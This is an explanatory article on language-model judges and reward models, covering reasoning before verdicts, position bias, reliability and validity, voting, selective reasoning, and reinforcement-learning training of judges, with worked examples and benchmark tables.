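# Language models that reason before judging, and how their verdicts are checked against real outcomes

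## What a judge model is and what it means to validate one

A judge model, or judge, is a large language model (LLM) that scores a piece of text or picks the better of two. The text is most often another language model's output, but people now also use judges to evaluate conversations, arguments, research ideas and scientific papers. Researchers usually call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". It became popular around 2023, mainly because paying people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive. Many of the newer judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argued that people had adopted judges faster than they had checked whether the verdicts could be trusted.

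Suppose a customer tells an online shop that her lamp arrived broken and she wants a refund. A support system drafts two replies. Reply A confirms in two sentences that the refund will reach her card within five days. Reply B is three warm paragraphs that apologise twice and describe the shop's packing standards but never mention the refund. The judge receives the message, both replies and an instruction to choose the more helpful one. It writes a few lines comparing them and ends with "A".

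*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge model as a mapping from a question and two responses to a verdict, optionally with a chain of thought. A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the tokens before it, so reasoning can shape the verdict only if the model writes it first. The reasons a judge writes for its verdict are called its rationale.

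The instruction can be detailed. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reprints the prompt from the 2023 MT-Bench study. It tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, to disregard the length and order of the answers, and to give a brief explanation before printing a letter for the winner or for a tie. Length may still affect the verdict despite this instruction.

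### Why people use judges, and in what forms

Some tasks need no judge, because a program can run code against unit tests or compare the answer to a sum with the known answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such checks only work where there is a correct answer or a specification to check against. The lamp customer example has neither. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different chatbots. Which poem is better isn't a matter of fact, unlike who is president of the United States.

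Developers use judges to evaluate models, such as checking whether a new version of the support system writes better replies than the old one, and to train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a model learns to predict their choices. That model then scores new answers from the system being trained, and training shifts the system towards answers that score well. A reward model is a model whose scores or choices are used to train another model or to select among its outputs. Developers can also skip the human comparisons and have a judge supply the labels. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) observe in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that this saves a great deal of money. However, it brings the judge's biases into the training data, including a preference for its own outputs and for answers in a particular position.

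Mistakes do more harm in training than in evaluation. A wrong verdict in an evaluation misplaces one system in a ranking, but a reward model that scores long apologies too highly will produce a support system that apologises at length after thousands of updates.

A judge can score one answer by itself, for example on a scale from 1 to 10, or compare two answers and name the better one. Comparison is the dominant form, according to Singh and colleagues. It works well for ranking answers, but a rule such as sending no reply that scores below 7 requires a separate score for each answer. Human raters can also use either method. Lambert describes scales on which annotators mark how much better one answer is, with five steps including a tie or eight steps without one, and notes that developers usually reduce the mark to a single bit before training. The result is a preference pair, which consists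 of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one.

Either form can come with a rubric, a written list of criteria. For the lamp case, the criteria might be that the reply tells the customer she will get her money and gives a date. People can write the rubric, or a model can derive one from the instruction, for example as a checklist of yes-or-no questions. Liu and colleagues say the main benefit is that rubrics make implicit standards explicit, so that others can inspect them. They also warn that an incomplete rubric can produce a misleading reward, even when the feedback is fluent. A judge using a rubric that covered tone, courtesy and apology but not the refund would choose Reply B.

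The forms are not interchangeable, though researchers easily treat them as if they were. In SummEval, a collection of human ratings of summaries, annotators looked at five summaries side by side and rated each from 1 to 5. Chehbouni and colleagues found that later studies tested judges against these ratings but had the judges use scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, see summaries one at a time or in pairs, and work from differing definitions of "fluency" or none at all. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on a search and recommendation system, takes a stricter position that seems right. It treats validation as covering only the tested combination of model version, prompt, rubric, scale, sampling settings and threshold, so the old validation no longer applies if the prompt changes.

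### Scalar and generative reward models

The standard reward model produces a number and nothing else. Developers take a language model, replace the part that predicts the next token with a small layer that outputs one value, and train it on preference pairs. This is a scalar reward model. The link between its numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. If the two answers have scores r_A and r_B, then

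P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose Reply A scores 1.2 and Reply B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and a difference of 0 gives 50%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 also give 73% because the formula uses only the difference, so a score of 1.2 can't be interpreted on its own.

Training adjusts the model to make the human choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the chosen answer. If people chose A in the example, this penalty is 0.31. If they chose B, it is 1.31, and training would move the two scores towards each other and eventually put B's above A's. The formula also assumes that every answer can be placed on a single scale from worse to better. Lambert notes that measured preferences may not be transitive: people may prefer A to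 B and B to C, yet prefer C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that.

A generative reward model gives its verdict as text. The judge in the lamp example is one, and it is also a reasoning judge because it writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Users of a generative model can read its rationale and change its criteria by rewriting the prompt, whereas changing a scalar model's criteria requires collecting new pairs and retraining. But a generative model is slower and costs more to run. Its verdict can still be turned into a number. In one method that Liu and colleagues describe, the model checks a solution step by step, and the probability it then assigns to the word "Yes" is used as the score.

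The two surveys of the field report different results on which kind of model is more accurate. Lambert reports that generative models tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Liu and colleagues report that generative models usually beat scalar ones built on the same base model in some reasoning tasks. These findings are compatible because Lambert considers reward-model benchmarks in general, while Liu and colleagues hold the base model fixed and look at reasoning problems. Neither finding is directly about judging a reply to a customer.

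Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to use a reward model. The system draws n answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In Lambert's example, four answers to a prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the system keeps the first. The model that wrote the answers does not change. If developers then train it on the selected answers, the method is called rejection sampling. A Bradley–Terry model is less reliable for picking the top answers across prompts than for picking the top answer to a single prompt, because its training only compares answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt would not change any predicted choice.

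Best-of-n selection tests a judge differently than a list of pairs does. When a judge scores sixteen drafts, the result depends on whether the top-scoring one is good, so a single bad draft with an inflated score is enough to spoil it. Liu and colleagues therefore caution that accuracy on pairs may not reflect how well a reward model performs in selection or training.

### Checking a judge in both orders

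When comparing two answers, many judges tend to favor one position, either first or second. The usual remedy is to ask twice, once with Reply A first and once with Reply B first. Two-order accuracy, which Singh and colleagues call consistent accuracy, is the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders.

Counting a pair as correct only when the judge is right in both orders is much stricter than ordinary accuracy. A judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%, because it is right in one order and wrong in the other on every pair. A judge that guesses independently each time has a one in four chance of being right twice, so chance level is 25% rather than 50%. A more realistic judge might, on 100 pairs, be right in both orders on 60, wrong in both on 15, and change its choice with the order on 25.

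| Judge | Ordinary accuracy | Same choice in both orders | Two-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Guesses independently each time | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| The judge with 100 pairs | 72.5% | 75% | 60% |

The middle and last columns need to stay separate because a judge can stick to a wrong choice. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that compare speech recordings, reports both figures. One of those models, SpeechJudge, consistently favored the second recording, and its accuracy differed by an average of 29.4 percentage points depending on whether the correct recording came first or second.

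The chance level for consistency depends on how often a judge calls a tie (*mimeo*, 2026). A judge that picks A, B or "tie" at random with equal odds, without reading anything, repeats its verdict a third of the time. A judge that is also guessing but calls a tie in 80% of cases, and splits the rest evenly between A and B, repeats its verdict 66% of the time.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same item again. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), which borrows its statistics from educational testing, expresses reliability as a share of variance. A value of 0.7, the conventional minimum, means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences in whatever quality the judge is tracking, and 30% is measurement error. Because the calculation uses no human reference,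 it can't show that this quality is helpfulness.

A changed verdict is not always a fault, either. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) calculates how often to expect one, using the Bradley–Terry formula. If two replies differ by 0.1 in score, the better one wins only 52.5% of the time, and two independent verdicts on the pair will disagree about half the time. At a difference of 3, they should disagree in about 9% of cases. Changed verdicts are therefore expected noise on close pairs but strong evidence of error on lopsided ones, so a single consistency figure is hard to interpret without knowing how close the pairs were.

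Construct validity is how well a score measures the quality it is named after. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is perfectly reliable, but it doesn't track temperature. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* to argue that a valid judge must meet two conditions. Its verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged, and it should change when an edit does. They tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the wording, while others made the claim overreach, for example by turning an effect in one basin into an effect in all basins. Human annotators decided which edits changed the right answer. When judges were compared at similar levels of stability, their verdicts stayed the same on 94.5% of the edits that didn't change the right answer, but changed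 on only 31.9% of the edits that did. The study tested only one quality, and results for others, such as helpfulness, could be better or worse.

Sometimes a judge's results are wrong because it was asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of several AI agents working together, in which a judge looked for false assertions by flagging any statement incompatible with the facts. An agent reporting a colleague's mistake had to restate it, and the judge counted the restatement as a false assertion. Three capable judges reproduced the problem when their labels were scored the same way. A stronger model would not have helped, because the measure itself was wrong.

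Criterion validity is how strongly a score is associated with the outcome it is meant to predict. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) distinguishes it from construct validity and from agreement between raters, and notes a known marketing result that satisfaction scores do not reliably predict what customers buy. Some schemes, including one that Chehbouni and colleagues adopt, count prediction as one component of construct validity. Keeping the two separate is more useful for judges, because a judge might accurately measure the warmth of a reply even if warmth has no effect on whether the customer orders again.

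An outcome here is what happened afterwards, such as a sale, a changed opinion or a later citation. An artefact is something produced that can be inspected, such as an agreed plan or a published paper. If the lamp customer and the shop settle on a replacement by Friday, their written agreement is an artefact, and anyone can check whether it names a date. Whether she shops there again is an outcome. Artefacts are available at once, but somebody has to decide what makes a good one. Outcomes don't require that decision, but they take longer to observe and have many causes. For example, the customer may leave because a competitor is cheaper, which will make a judge look wrong even if it rated the shop's reply correctly.

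### Three tests of a judge

The most common test of a judge model is whether its scores agree with those of human raters. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), a benchmark for sales conversations, compares its automated scores with human experts' scores on 500 dialogues from each of four models and finds an average correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. The automated scores evidently reflect much the same qualities as the experts' scores, but this comparison doesn't show whether a real buyer would respond to those qualities.

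Another test is whether the judge's reasons are sound. In the lamp case, the judge might choose Reply A and write that it apologises more sincerely, when A does not apologise at all. A test of agreement would still count the verdict as correct, but someone who read the rationale would not rely on that judge for the next pair.

The remaining test is whether the judge's scores predict outcomes. The shop could randomly send each of a few thousand customers one of the two kinds of reply, record who writes again to ask where the money is, and see whether the replies the judge scored higher led to fewer such messages.

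## The case for reasoning before the verdict

A language model can work through a problem in writing before it judges an answer, but a scalar reward model must evaluate the answer in a single pass through the network. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) argued in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* that this limits scalar models, because they cannot reason explicitly about the answer.

Builders of reasoning judges also argue that scalar models generalise poorly. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) say in *Generative Reward Models* that scalar models are accurate on data that resembles their training pairs but struggle with new kinds of task. The shop in the lamp example could train a scalar model on thousands of refund messages and find it unreliable once customers start asking about warranties. A bare score also does not show whether Reply A earned it by mentioning the refund or by being polite.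 *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), a paper on extending reinforcement learning beyond maths and code, lists rationales that justify a judgement as one advantage of generative reward models.

Ankner and colleagues pointed out in August 2024 that ordinary language models prompted to reason before judging generally did worse than scalar reward models at picking the preferred answer from a pair, although such prompting seems to address all these complaints. Three groups therefore trained models to judge with written reasoning, and published their results between August and October of that year.

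### Three designs from 2024

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, worked on maths problems and word puzzles, where a solution is either right or wrong. Researchers often call a reward model for such tasks a verifier. This one reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes out a step-by-step check, and then gets the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". Its score is the probability of "Yes", as in the method described earlier:

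score = P("Yes" | problem, solution, written check)

For best-of-n selection, a probability is more useful than a yes or no because it can rank solutions that would all get a "Yes".

Training such a verifier takes examples of good checks. Filtering model-written checks for correct verdicts still leaves many poor ones, because a model that guesses is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, a solution known to reach the right answer and had it compare the solution being checked with that one as it wrote. They then kept the checks with correct verdicts and used them to train smaller models from Google's Gemma family, without the known solution.

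In one of their examples, a man replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix at $10 and two other services at $10 each, with 20% off those two for taking both. The proposed solution charges him $8 for the two services instead of $16. A scalar verifier scored this solution 0.999. The reasoning verifier worked out the $16 and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015 over repeated checks. This example was picked to show the method at its best. In another, where the solution contained an algebra mistake, the scalar verifier's score was 0.827 and the reasoning verifier's was a much less decisive 0.438.

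On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems like those used in training, selecting among Gemini's solutions with the reasoning verifier raised the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. That gain is over using no verifier, and the gain over a scalar verifier is smaller. The difference is easiest to see on less familiar questions from MMLU, a large multi-subject exam. Here the verifiers had trained only on grade-school maths:

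| MMLU subject | No verifier | Scalar verifier | Reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school maths | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College maths | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from having any verifier. Reasoning adds between 0.5 and 3.5 points, and more as the questions get further from the training material, which supports the argument about generalisation. On competition problems, the reasoning verifier matched the scalar verifier's best-of-32 result while choosing from 6.4 times fewer solutions. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that answers "Yes" or "No" without writing out a check first. It did about as well as the scalar verifier or slightly better, so the gain from reasoning seems to come from the written check rather than from replacing a number with a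 word.

Ankner and colleagues kept a numerical score in their critique-out-loud reward model, which has a part that produces text and a layer that outputs the score. The model first writes a critique of a single answer, and the scoring layer then reads the prompt, the answer and the critique. To train it, they had a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, write critiques of the chosen and rejected answers in each preference pair, and taught the reward model to write similar ones. They then replaced the larger model's critiques with the reward model's own, since the scoring layer will have only those once it is in use, and trained the layer on them using the Bradley–Terry formula.

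They compared the critique models with scalar models built on the same base, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, critiques raised accuracy by 4.65 points for the smaller model and 5.84 for the larger one. The gains were smaller when the models chose the best of 16 responses to each of 500 demanding prompts, with win rates rising by 1.84 and 0.89 points. These figures may still overstate the method's benefit. Llama 3.1 405B labelled the training pairs, wrote the example critiques and also decided which responses won on the 500 prompts. The scalar models learned only from its labels, while the critique models also learned from its explanations, so part of the gain may come from richer training data and not from reasoning when judging.

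Mahan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B produce its own training material, using a method called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner). The model writes its reasoning and a verdict for each preference pair, and the developers train it on only the reasoning that led to correct verdicts. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of 61,000 pairs about general instructions, the trained judge scored 67.4%, about the same as the untrained one's 67.75%. This is probably because there are only two possible verdicts, so bad reasoning reaches the correct one half the time and passes the filter, the reason Zhang and colleagues gave for their own filtered checks.

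A version that also used the mistakes did much better. For each pair, Mahan and colleagues compared reasoning that led to the right verdict with reasoning that led to the wrong one, and trained the model to make the former more probable. They trained one judge this way on UltraFeedback and another on UltraInteract, a collection about maths, code and logic. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs from each judge's training collection and on RewardBench, which was new to the models. Each verdict from a reasoning judge is the majority verdict across 32 samples.

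| Judge | UltraFeedback, held-out pairs | RewardBench, all pairs | UltraInteract, held-out pairs | RewardBench, reasoning pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 73–74% | below 78.9% | about 94% | below 50% |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 67.8% | 75.2% or 77.8% | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| Trained to reason | 73.9% | 81.9% | 90.2% | 87.2% |

(The paper gives two figures for the untrained judge on RewardBench.) The trained reasoning judge only matches the scalar model on familiar data, and does slightly worse on UltraInteract, but it does much better on unfamiliar data. The scalar model trained on maths, code and logic scored below chance on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, even though they cover similar subjects. These results are the best evidence from 2024 that reasoning helps a judge to generalise.

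Reasoning before the verdict doesn't help equally everywhere, though. Mahan and colleagues also trained a generative model to give its verdict with no reasoning. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 78.9% on RewardBench and roughly matched the reasoning judge on chat and reasoning pairs. The reasoning judge's lead came mostly from safety, where it scored 91.0% and the best model without reasoning scored 81.8%. After training on UltraInteract, the gap on reasoning pairs was much wider, with the reasoning judge at 87.2% and the judge without reasoning at 70.8%. But on pairs outside the reasoning category, the reasoning judge trained on UltraInteract scored 75.0%, three points below the untrained judge.

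In one of their examples, which resembles the lamp case, a user asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge compared the answers on helpfulness, depth and detail and chose the longer one. The trained judge noted that the short answer lacked detail but chose it because the user had asked for two species. Both judges reasoned before the verdict, so writing out reasons was not enough to choose the right answer here.

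A judge's accuracy also depends on who wrote the reasoning it learns from. When Mahan and colleagues trained their judge entirely on reasoning from GPT-4, a much stronger model, accuracy fell to 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench, below the untrained judge on both. Ankner and colleagues found a similar effect in their smaller model, whose win rate dropped by 3.31 points when they left the large model's critiques in place while training the scoring layer. Learning from another model's reasoning isn't always harmful, since the Gemma verifiers learned from Gemini's checks, but those checks were about maths and Gemini had a correct solution to refer to.

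### Voting over several judgements

A scalar model gives the same answer the same score every time, but a reasoning judge picks its words partly at random, so a second run can produce different reasoning and a different verdict. Developers can use this variation to improve accuracy by running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict or the average score.

Suppose that a judge is right 70% of the time and that its five votes on a pair are independent. The majority is right when at least three votes are:

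P(3 right) + P(4 right) + P(5 right) = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

So five votes raise accuracy from 70% to about 84%. With 32 votes it would be about 99%.

Votes from one model are rarely independent in this way, because whatever misled the judge the first time is still there the second time. Suppose that 60 pairs in every 100 are easy for the judge, which gets them right 90% of the time, and that the other 40 contain something misleading, such as a warm reply that never mentions the refund. The judge is right on only 40% of those, so its overall accuracy is still 70%. A majority of five is right on 99% of the easy pairs but only 32% of the misleading ones, which comes to 72% overall, a gain of two points instead of the earlier fourteen. Voting removes random error but strengthens any consistent tendency, so with many more votes the majority would be wrong on nearly all the misleading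 pairs and accuracy would fall towards 60%.

The measured gains look much more like this second case. Mahan and colleagues found that 32 votes added 1.6 points on UltraFeedback, 4.6 on UltraInteract, and between 3.8 and 4.9 on RewardBench. Ankner and colleagues averaged scores over several critiques and gained at most 0.70 points, and only on reasoning tasks. Zhang and colleagues had better results with maths, where two votes beat a single check and more votes kept helping. Calculation errors are probably closer to random than a preference for long answers is.

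### Principles written for each question

DeepSeek-GRM, a reasoning judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was designed for repeated sampling. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Given a question and one or more answers, the model first writes principles for judging that question. It then uses them to critique the answers and gives each a score from 1 to 10. For the lamp customer, the principles might be that the reply confirms the refund and gives a date, while a question about a poem would get different ones. Like RM-R1, J1 and other judges from the same year, DeepSeek-GRM was trained partly by reinforcement learning.

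An early experiment shows that the quality of the principles matters. GPT-4o scored 76.1% on a set of difficult chat pairs with no principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. It scored 77.8% when it used only principles that had led to correct verdicts in earlier runs. For Gemma 2 27B, the model on which DeepSeek built its judge, the three scores were 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0%. Selecting principles this way gave them an unfair advantage because it required knowing the right answers, but the results suggest that a judge could benefit from learning to write better principles. Removing the principles from the finished judge lowered its average accuracy across four benchmarks from 69.9% to 67.5%.

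To vote, DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores from all its runs. If three runs score Reply A at 8, 7 and 8 and Reply B at 8, 8 and 6, then A wins by 23 to 22, even though the first run had them level. Each run also writes new principles, so the total draws on more points of view than one run would. The gains from more samples were as follows:

| Samples | Adding up all scores | Adding up the better half |
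|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | – |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

The 3.1-point gain from 32 samples is measured from a low starting point. A single run scores 69.9% when the model takes the most probable token at each step instead of sampling at random. Compared with that score, 32 sampled runs gain 1.1 points, of which only 0.4 come from increasing the number of runs from 8 to 32. The last column does better because a separate scalar reward model discards the half of the runs whose principles and critiques look least reliable. In favour of sampling, Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek found that 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge roughly matched a 671-billion-parameter version on RewardBench.

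In the same results, DeepSeek-GRM did worse than a scalar model on a benchmark of pairs with verifiably correct answers, where reasoning might be expected to help most. It scored 59.8%, or 63.2% with its best form of voting, while the scalar model, built on the same base and compatible data, scored 66.7%. The scalar model did much worse on another benchmark, at 57.9% against 69.0%, and slightly worse on average. Longer reasoning did not ensure better verdicts either. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length about hard problems, did worse on a sample of 300 RewardBench questions than a 236-billion-parameter judge from the same project. Reasoning verifiers therefore seem to succeed on maths in large part because they are trained on good mathematical checks, and their success may not carry over to a general judge that only writes critiques.

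### The cost, and reasoning only when it is needed

The main practical objection to reasoning judges is the computation they require, because each rationale may run to several hundred tokens. Scoring sixteen drafts with 32 votes each requires 512 rationales per prompt, and training repeats this for thousands of prompts. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares judges with and without reasoning and reports that reasoning can improve accuracy substantially, but that the gain depends on the task and often requires much more computation.

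A common proposal is to use reasoning only for the cases that need it. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a scalar reward model scores every pair of responses and a reasoning judge decides the pairs on which the reward model is uncertain. This was significantly more accurate than sending the same number of pairs to the judge at random, so the reward model's uncertainty helps to identify pairs where reasoning improves the verdict.

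Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, do without the separate scalar model. Their judge first gives several answers without reasoning and accepts the most common one if at least 80% of them agree. With five answers, four votes for Reply A would be enough to accept it, while a three-to-two split would trigger reasoning. The judge then writes several longer answers, and a small scoring model picks the best one. About 58% of the benchmark questions needed no reasoning.

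How many tokens this saves depends on the comparison. Suppose a quick answer takes 5 tokens and a reasoned one 500. Five quick answers to every question, plus one reasoned answer to the remaining 42%, average 235 tokens per question, less than half the 500 needed to always reason once. With five reasoned answers to each of those hard questions, the average rises to 1,075 tokens, more than twice the 500 but less than half the 2,500 needed to write five reasoned answers to every question.

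On RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, their 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 70.1% accuracy, the same as the best scalar model in the comparison, which has 8 billion parameters. The judge was much better on the hard pairs (59.5% against 46.6%) and worse on the easy ones (79.5% against 89.0%). A 14-billion-parameter version averaged 76.4%.

These savings rely on the judge being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. If a judge's quick answers favour the warm but useless reply 90% of the time, at least four out of five quick answers will agree on it in about 92% of cases, and the judge will not go on to reason. A confident scalar model can let the same mistake through. The danger is greatest on unfamiliar material, which is also where Mahan and colleagues found that reasoning helped most. *Reasoning Is Not Free* proposes a routing method that keeps to a fixed budget and allows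 for differences between the data used to set it up and the data it is later used on. It beat other routing methods on several unfamiliar benchmarks. But when developers set it to allow for very large differences, it becomes too conservative about the budget and uses reasoning less than it should.

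## Training judges by reinforcement learning on checkable verdicts

Language-model judges built in 2024 learned mostly by imitating reasoning that had led to correct verdicts. In 2025 several groups moved to reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes multiple judgements of the same pair of responses and training makes the ones with the right verdict more probable.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers had already worked well in mathematics, where a program can compare a final answer with the known one. A program can't work out which of two replies is more helpful to a customer with a broken lamp, but it can check a judge's verdict against the label that comes with a preference pair. If the label marks Reply A as better, the program only has to check whether the judgement ends in "A".

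The labels don't all mean the same thing, though. The label on a maths pair records which solution reaches the correct answer, while the label on the lamp pair records what somebody preferred or how the developers made the pair. Training rewards agreement with the label in both cases, so what a judge learns depends on what its labels record.

### How GRPO works

Most of these judges use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced for maths in 2024. The judge writes a group of judgements of one pair, and each gets a reward r. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each judgement did than the rest of its group, which is called its advantage:

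A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the judge writes eight judgements of the lamp pair. Six choose Reply A, which is correct, and get a reward of 1. Two choose Reply B and get 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct judgement has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.58 and each wrong one has −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.73. Training makes the words of the six correct judgements somewhat more probable and the words of the two wrong ones much less probable. (Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, calculate the standard deviation slightly differently, which would give +0.54 and −1.62.)

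If only one of the eight were correct, it would get +2.65 and the others −0.38, so a rare success has a large effect. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. A judge that is right 95% of the time on an easy pair will produce an all-correct group about two times in three, while one that is right half the time will almost never produce a uniform group. Training therefore draws mostly on pairs on which the judge's verdicts vary.

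Comparing judgements within a group also helps with lucky guesses, which spoiled some of the filtered training data in 2024. In the group above, a guess would get +0.58 or −1.73 with equal odds, an average of −0.58, so training discourages guessing whenever the rest of the group does better than chance. A lucky guess still gets the same score as a sound judgement in the same group, so some developers also reward correct rationales.

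The full objective that GRPO maximises is

average over the group of min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β × KL

Here ρ_i is the probability of a judgement under the current model, divided by its probability under the version that generated it. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a correct judgement by more than 20% brings no further benefit, which limits how much a single batch can change the model. KL measures how far the judge has moved from a reference model, usually the one it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

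Because GRPO standardises rewards, a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one gives the same advantages as 1 and 0. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a penalty for wrong verdicts when training a judge with 8 billion parameters. Its score fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on one benchmark and from 73.4% to 70.8% on another, and rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on a third. If the penalty only moved the reward for a wrong verdict from 0 to −1, the advantages did not change, and these differences are mostly chance. A gap of two or three points between two judges may therefore mean little.

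### Collecting or making the pairs

J1 learns from 22,000 pairs of responses that contain no human preferences. In about 5,000 pairs, both responses are solutions to a maths problem, and the better one is the one that reaches the known answer. The other 17,000 use real requests to ChatGPT. To make the worse response, a language model writes a distorted version of the request and answers that instead. For the lamp customer, the distorted request might ask how the shop packs its lamps. A good answer to that would closely resemble Reply B, which describes the packing standards and never mentions the refund.

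Labeling a response to the wrong question as the worse of a pair takes few resources, and the label is nearly always right. The judge can learn from these labels to notice when a response doesn't address the question, but not to predict which of two relevant replies a customer would prefer.

The other designs start from existing collections. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines a large set of general preference pairs with pairs about code and maths. Hong and colleagues use HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of about 10,000 human-labelled pairs. JudgePanel, which Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built at Amazon, uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. GRAM-R², another reasoning judge, uses self-training on unlabelled data, with a model's own verdicts replacing the missing labels.

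Researchers discard some human labels before training the judge. Hong and colleagues had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judge each pair ten times, and dropped pairs for which it never gave the human verdict. They kept 6,000 of the 10,000 pairs. Qian and colleagues started with 20,000 votes and kept about 8,500 after removing those that a group of strong models did not reproduce. This filtering removes careless votes, but it also removes cases in which people wanted something that the models failed to recognise, so the judge trains on preferences that language models already share.

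### Copying reasoning first

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen reasoning that the judge already produces some of the time, so most developers first train the judge to copy judgements from a stronger model. For RM-R1, models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 8,700 judgements, each justifying the response labelled as better. For Think-RM, Hong and colleagues kept the longest of QwQ-32B's correct judgements on each pair of responses, because they believed longer reasoning contains more second thoughts and checks. This gave higher accuracy on every benchmark than keeping the shortest, although the resulting judge also wrote more. J1 skips this stage and starts with reinforcement learning.

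Chen and colleagues measured what each part of their training added, using Qwen2.5-32B as the base model. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, including its category of hard chat pairs.

| Training of the 32B judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 74.3% | 86.8% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 92.5% | 81.5% | 89.7% | 94.4% | 89.5% |
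| With rubrics | 93.0% | 82.5% | 90.8% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| With rubrics and sorting by task | 92.3% | 82.6% | 91.6% | 96.3% | 90.8% |
| With copied reasoning as well (RM-R1) | 95.3% | 83.1% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 91.4% |

They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, although it accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained and each later addition brings only 0.6 or 0.7. Copied reasoning seems to matter more for stability. In a 14-billion-parameter version trained without examples to copy, the reward dropped sharply near the end of training, while the version that started from copied reasoning improved smoothly.

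Think-RM gives a different picture. Its base model is Llama 3.1 8B, which is much smaller, and copying accounts for most of its improvement on unfamiliar material:

| Test | Untrained | After copying | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (like the training pairs) | 67.5% | 74.9% | 81.5% |
| HelpSteer3 (somewhat different) | 65.3% | 71.5% | 73.3% |
| RewardBench | 71.0% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
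| RM-Bench | 63.8% | 75.2% | 75.1% |

Reinforcement learning added 6.7 points on pairs like those used in training but almost nothing on RM-Bench. It did shorten the average judgement there from about 3,200 tokens to 1,800 with no real loss of accuracy, so it mainly removed repetition that the judge had copied from QwQ-32B.

Hong and colleagues also compared one long judgement from Think-RM with a vote over sixteen short ones. The short judgements came from judges trained to write brief explanations, with the same base model and training pairs as Think-RM. Voting reached at most 68.6% on RM-Bench and used about 6,300 tokens per pair, while Think-RM reached 75.1% with 1,800 tokens. A judge that reasons at length can at least go back and check its work, so the result fits the earlier finding that voting can't correct a mistake the judge makes consistently.

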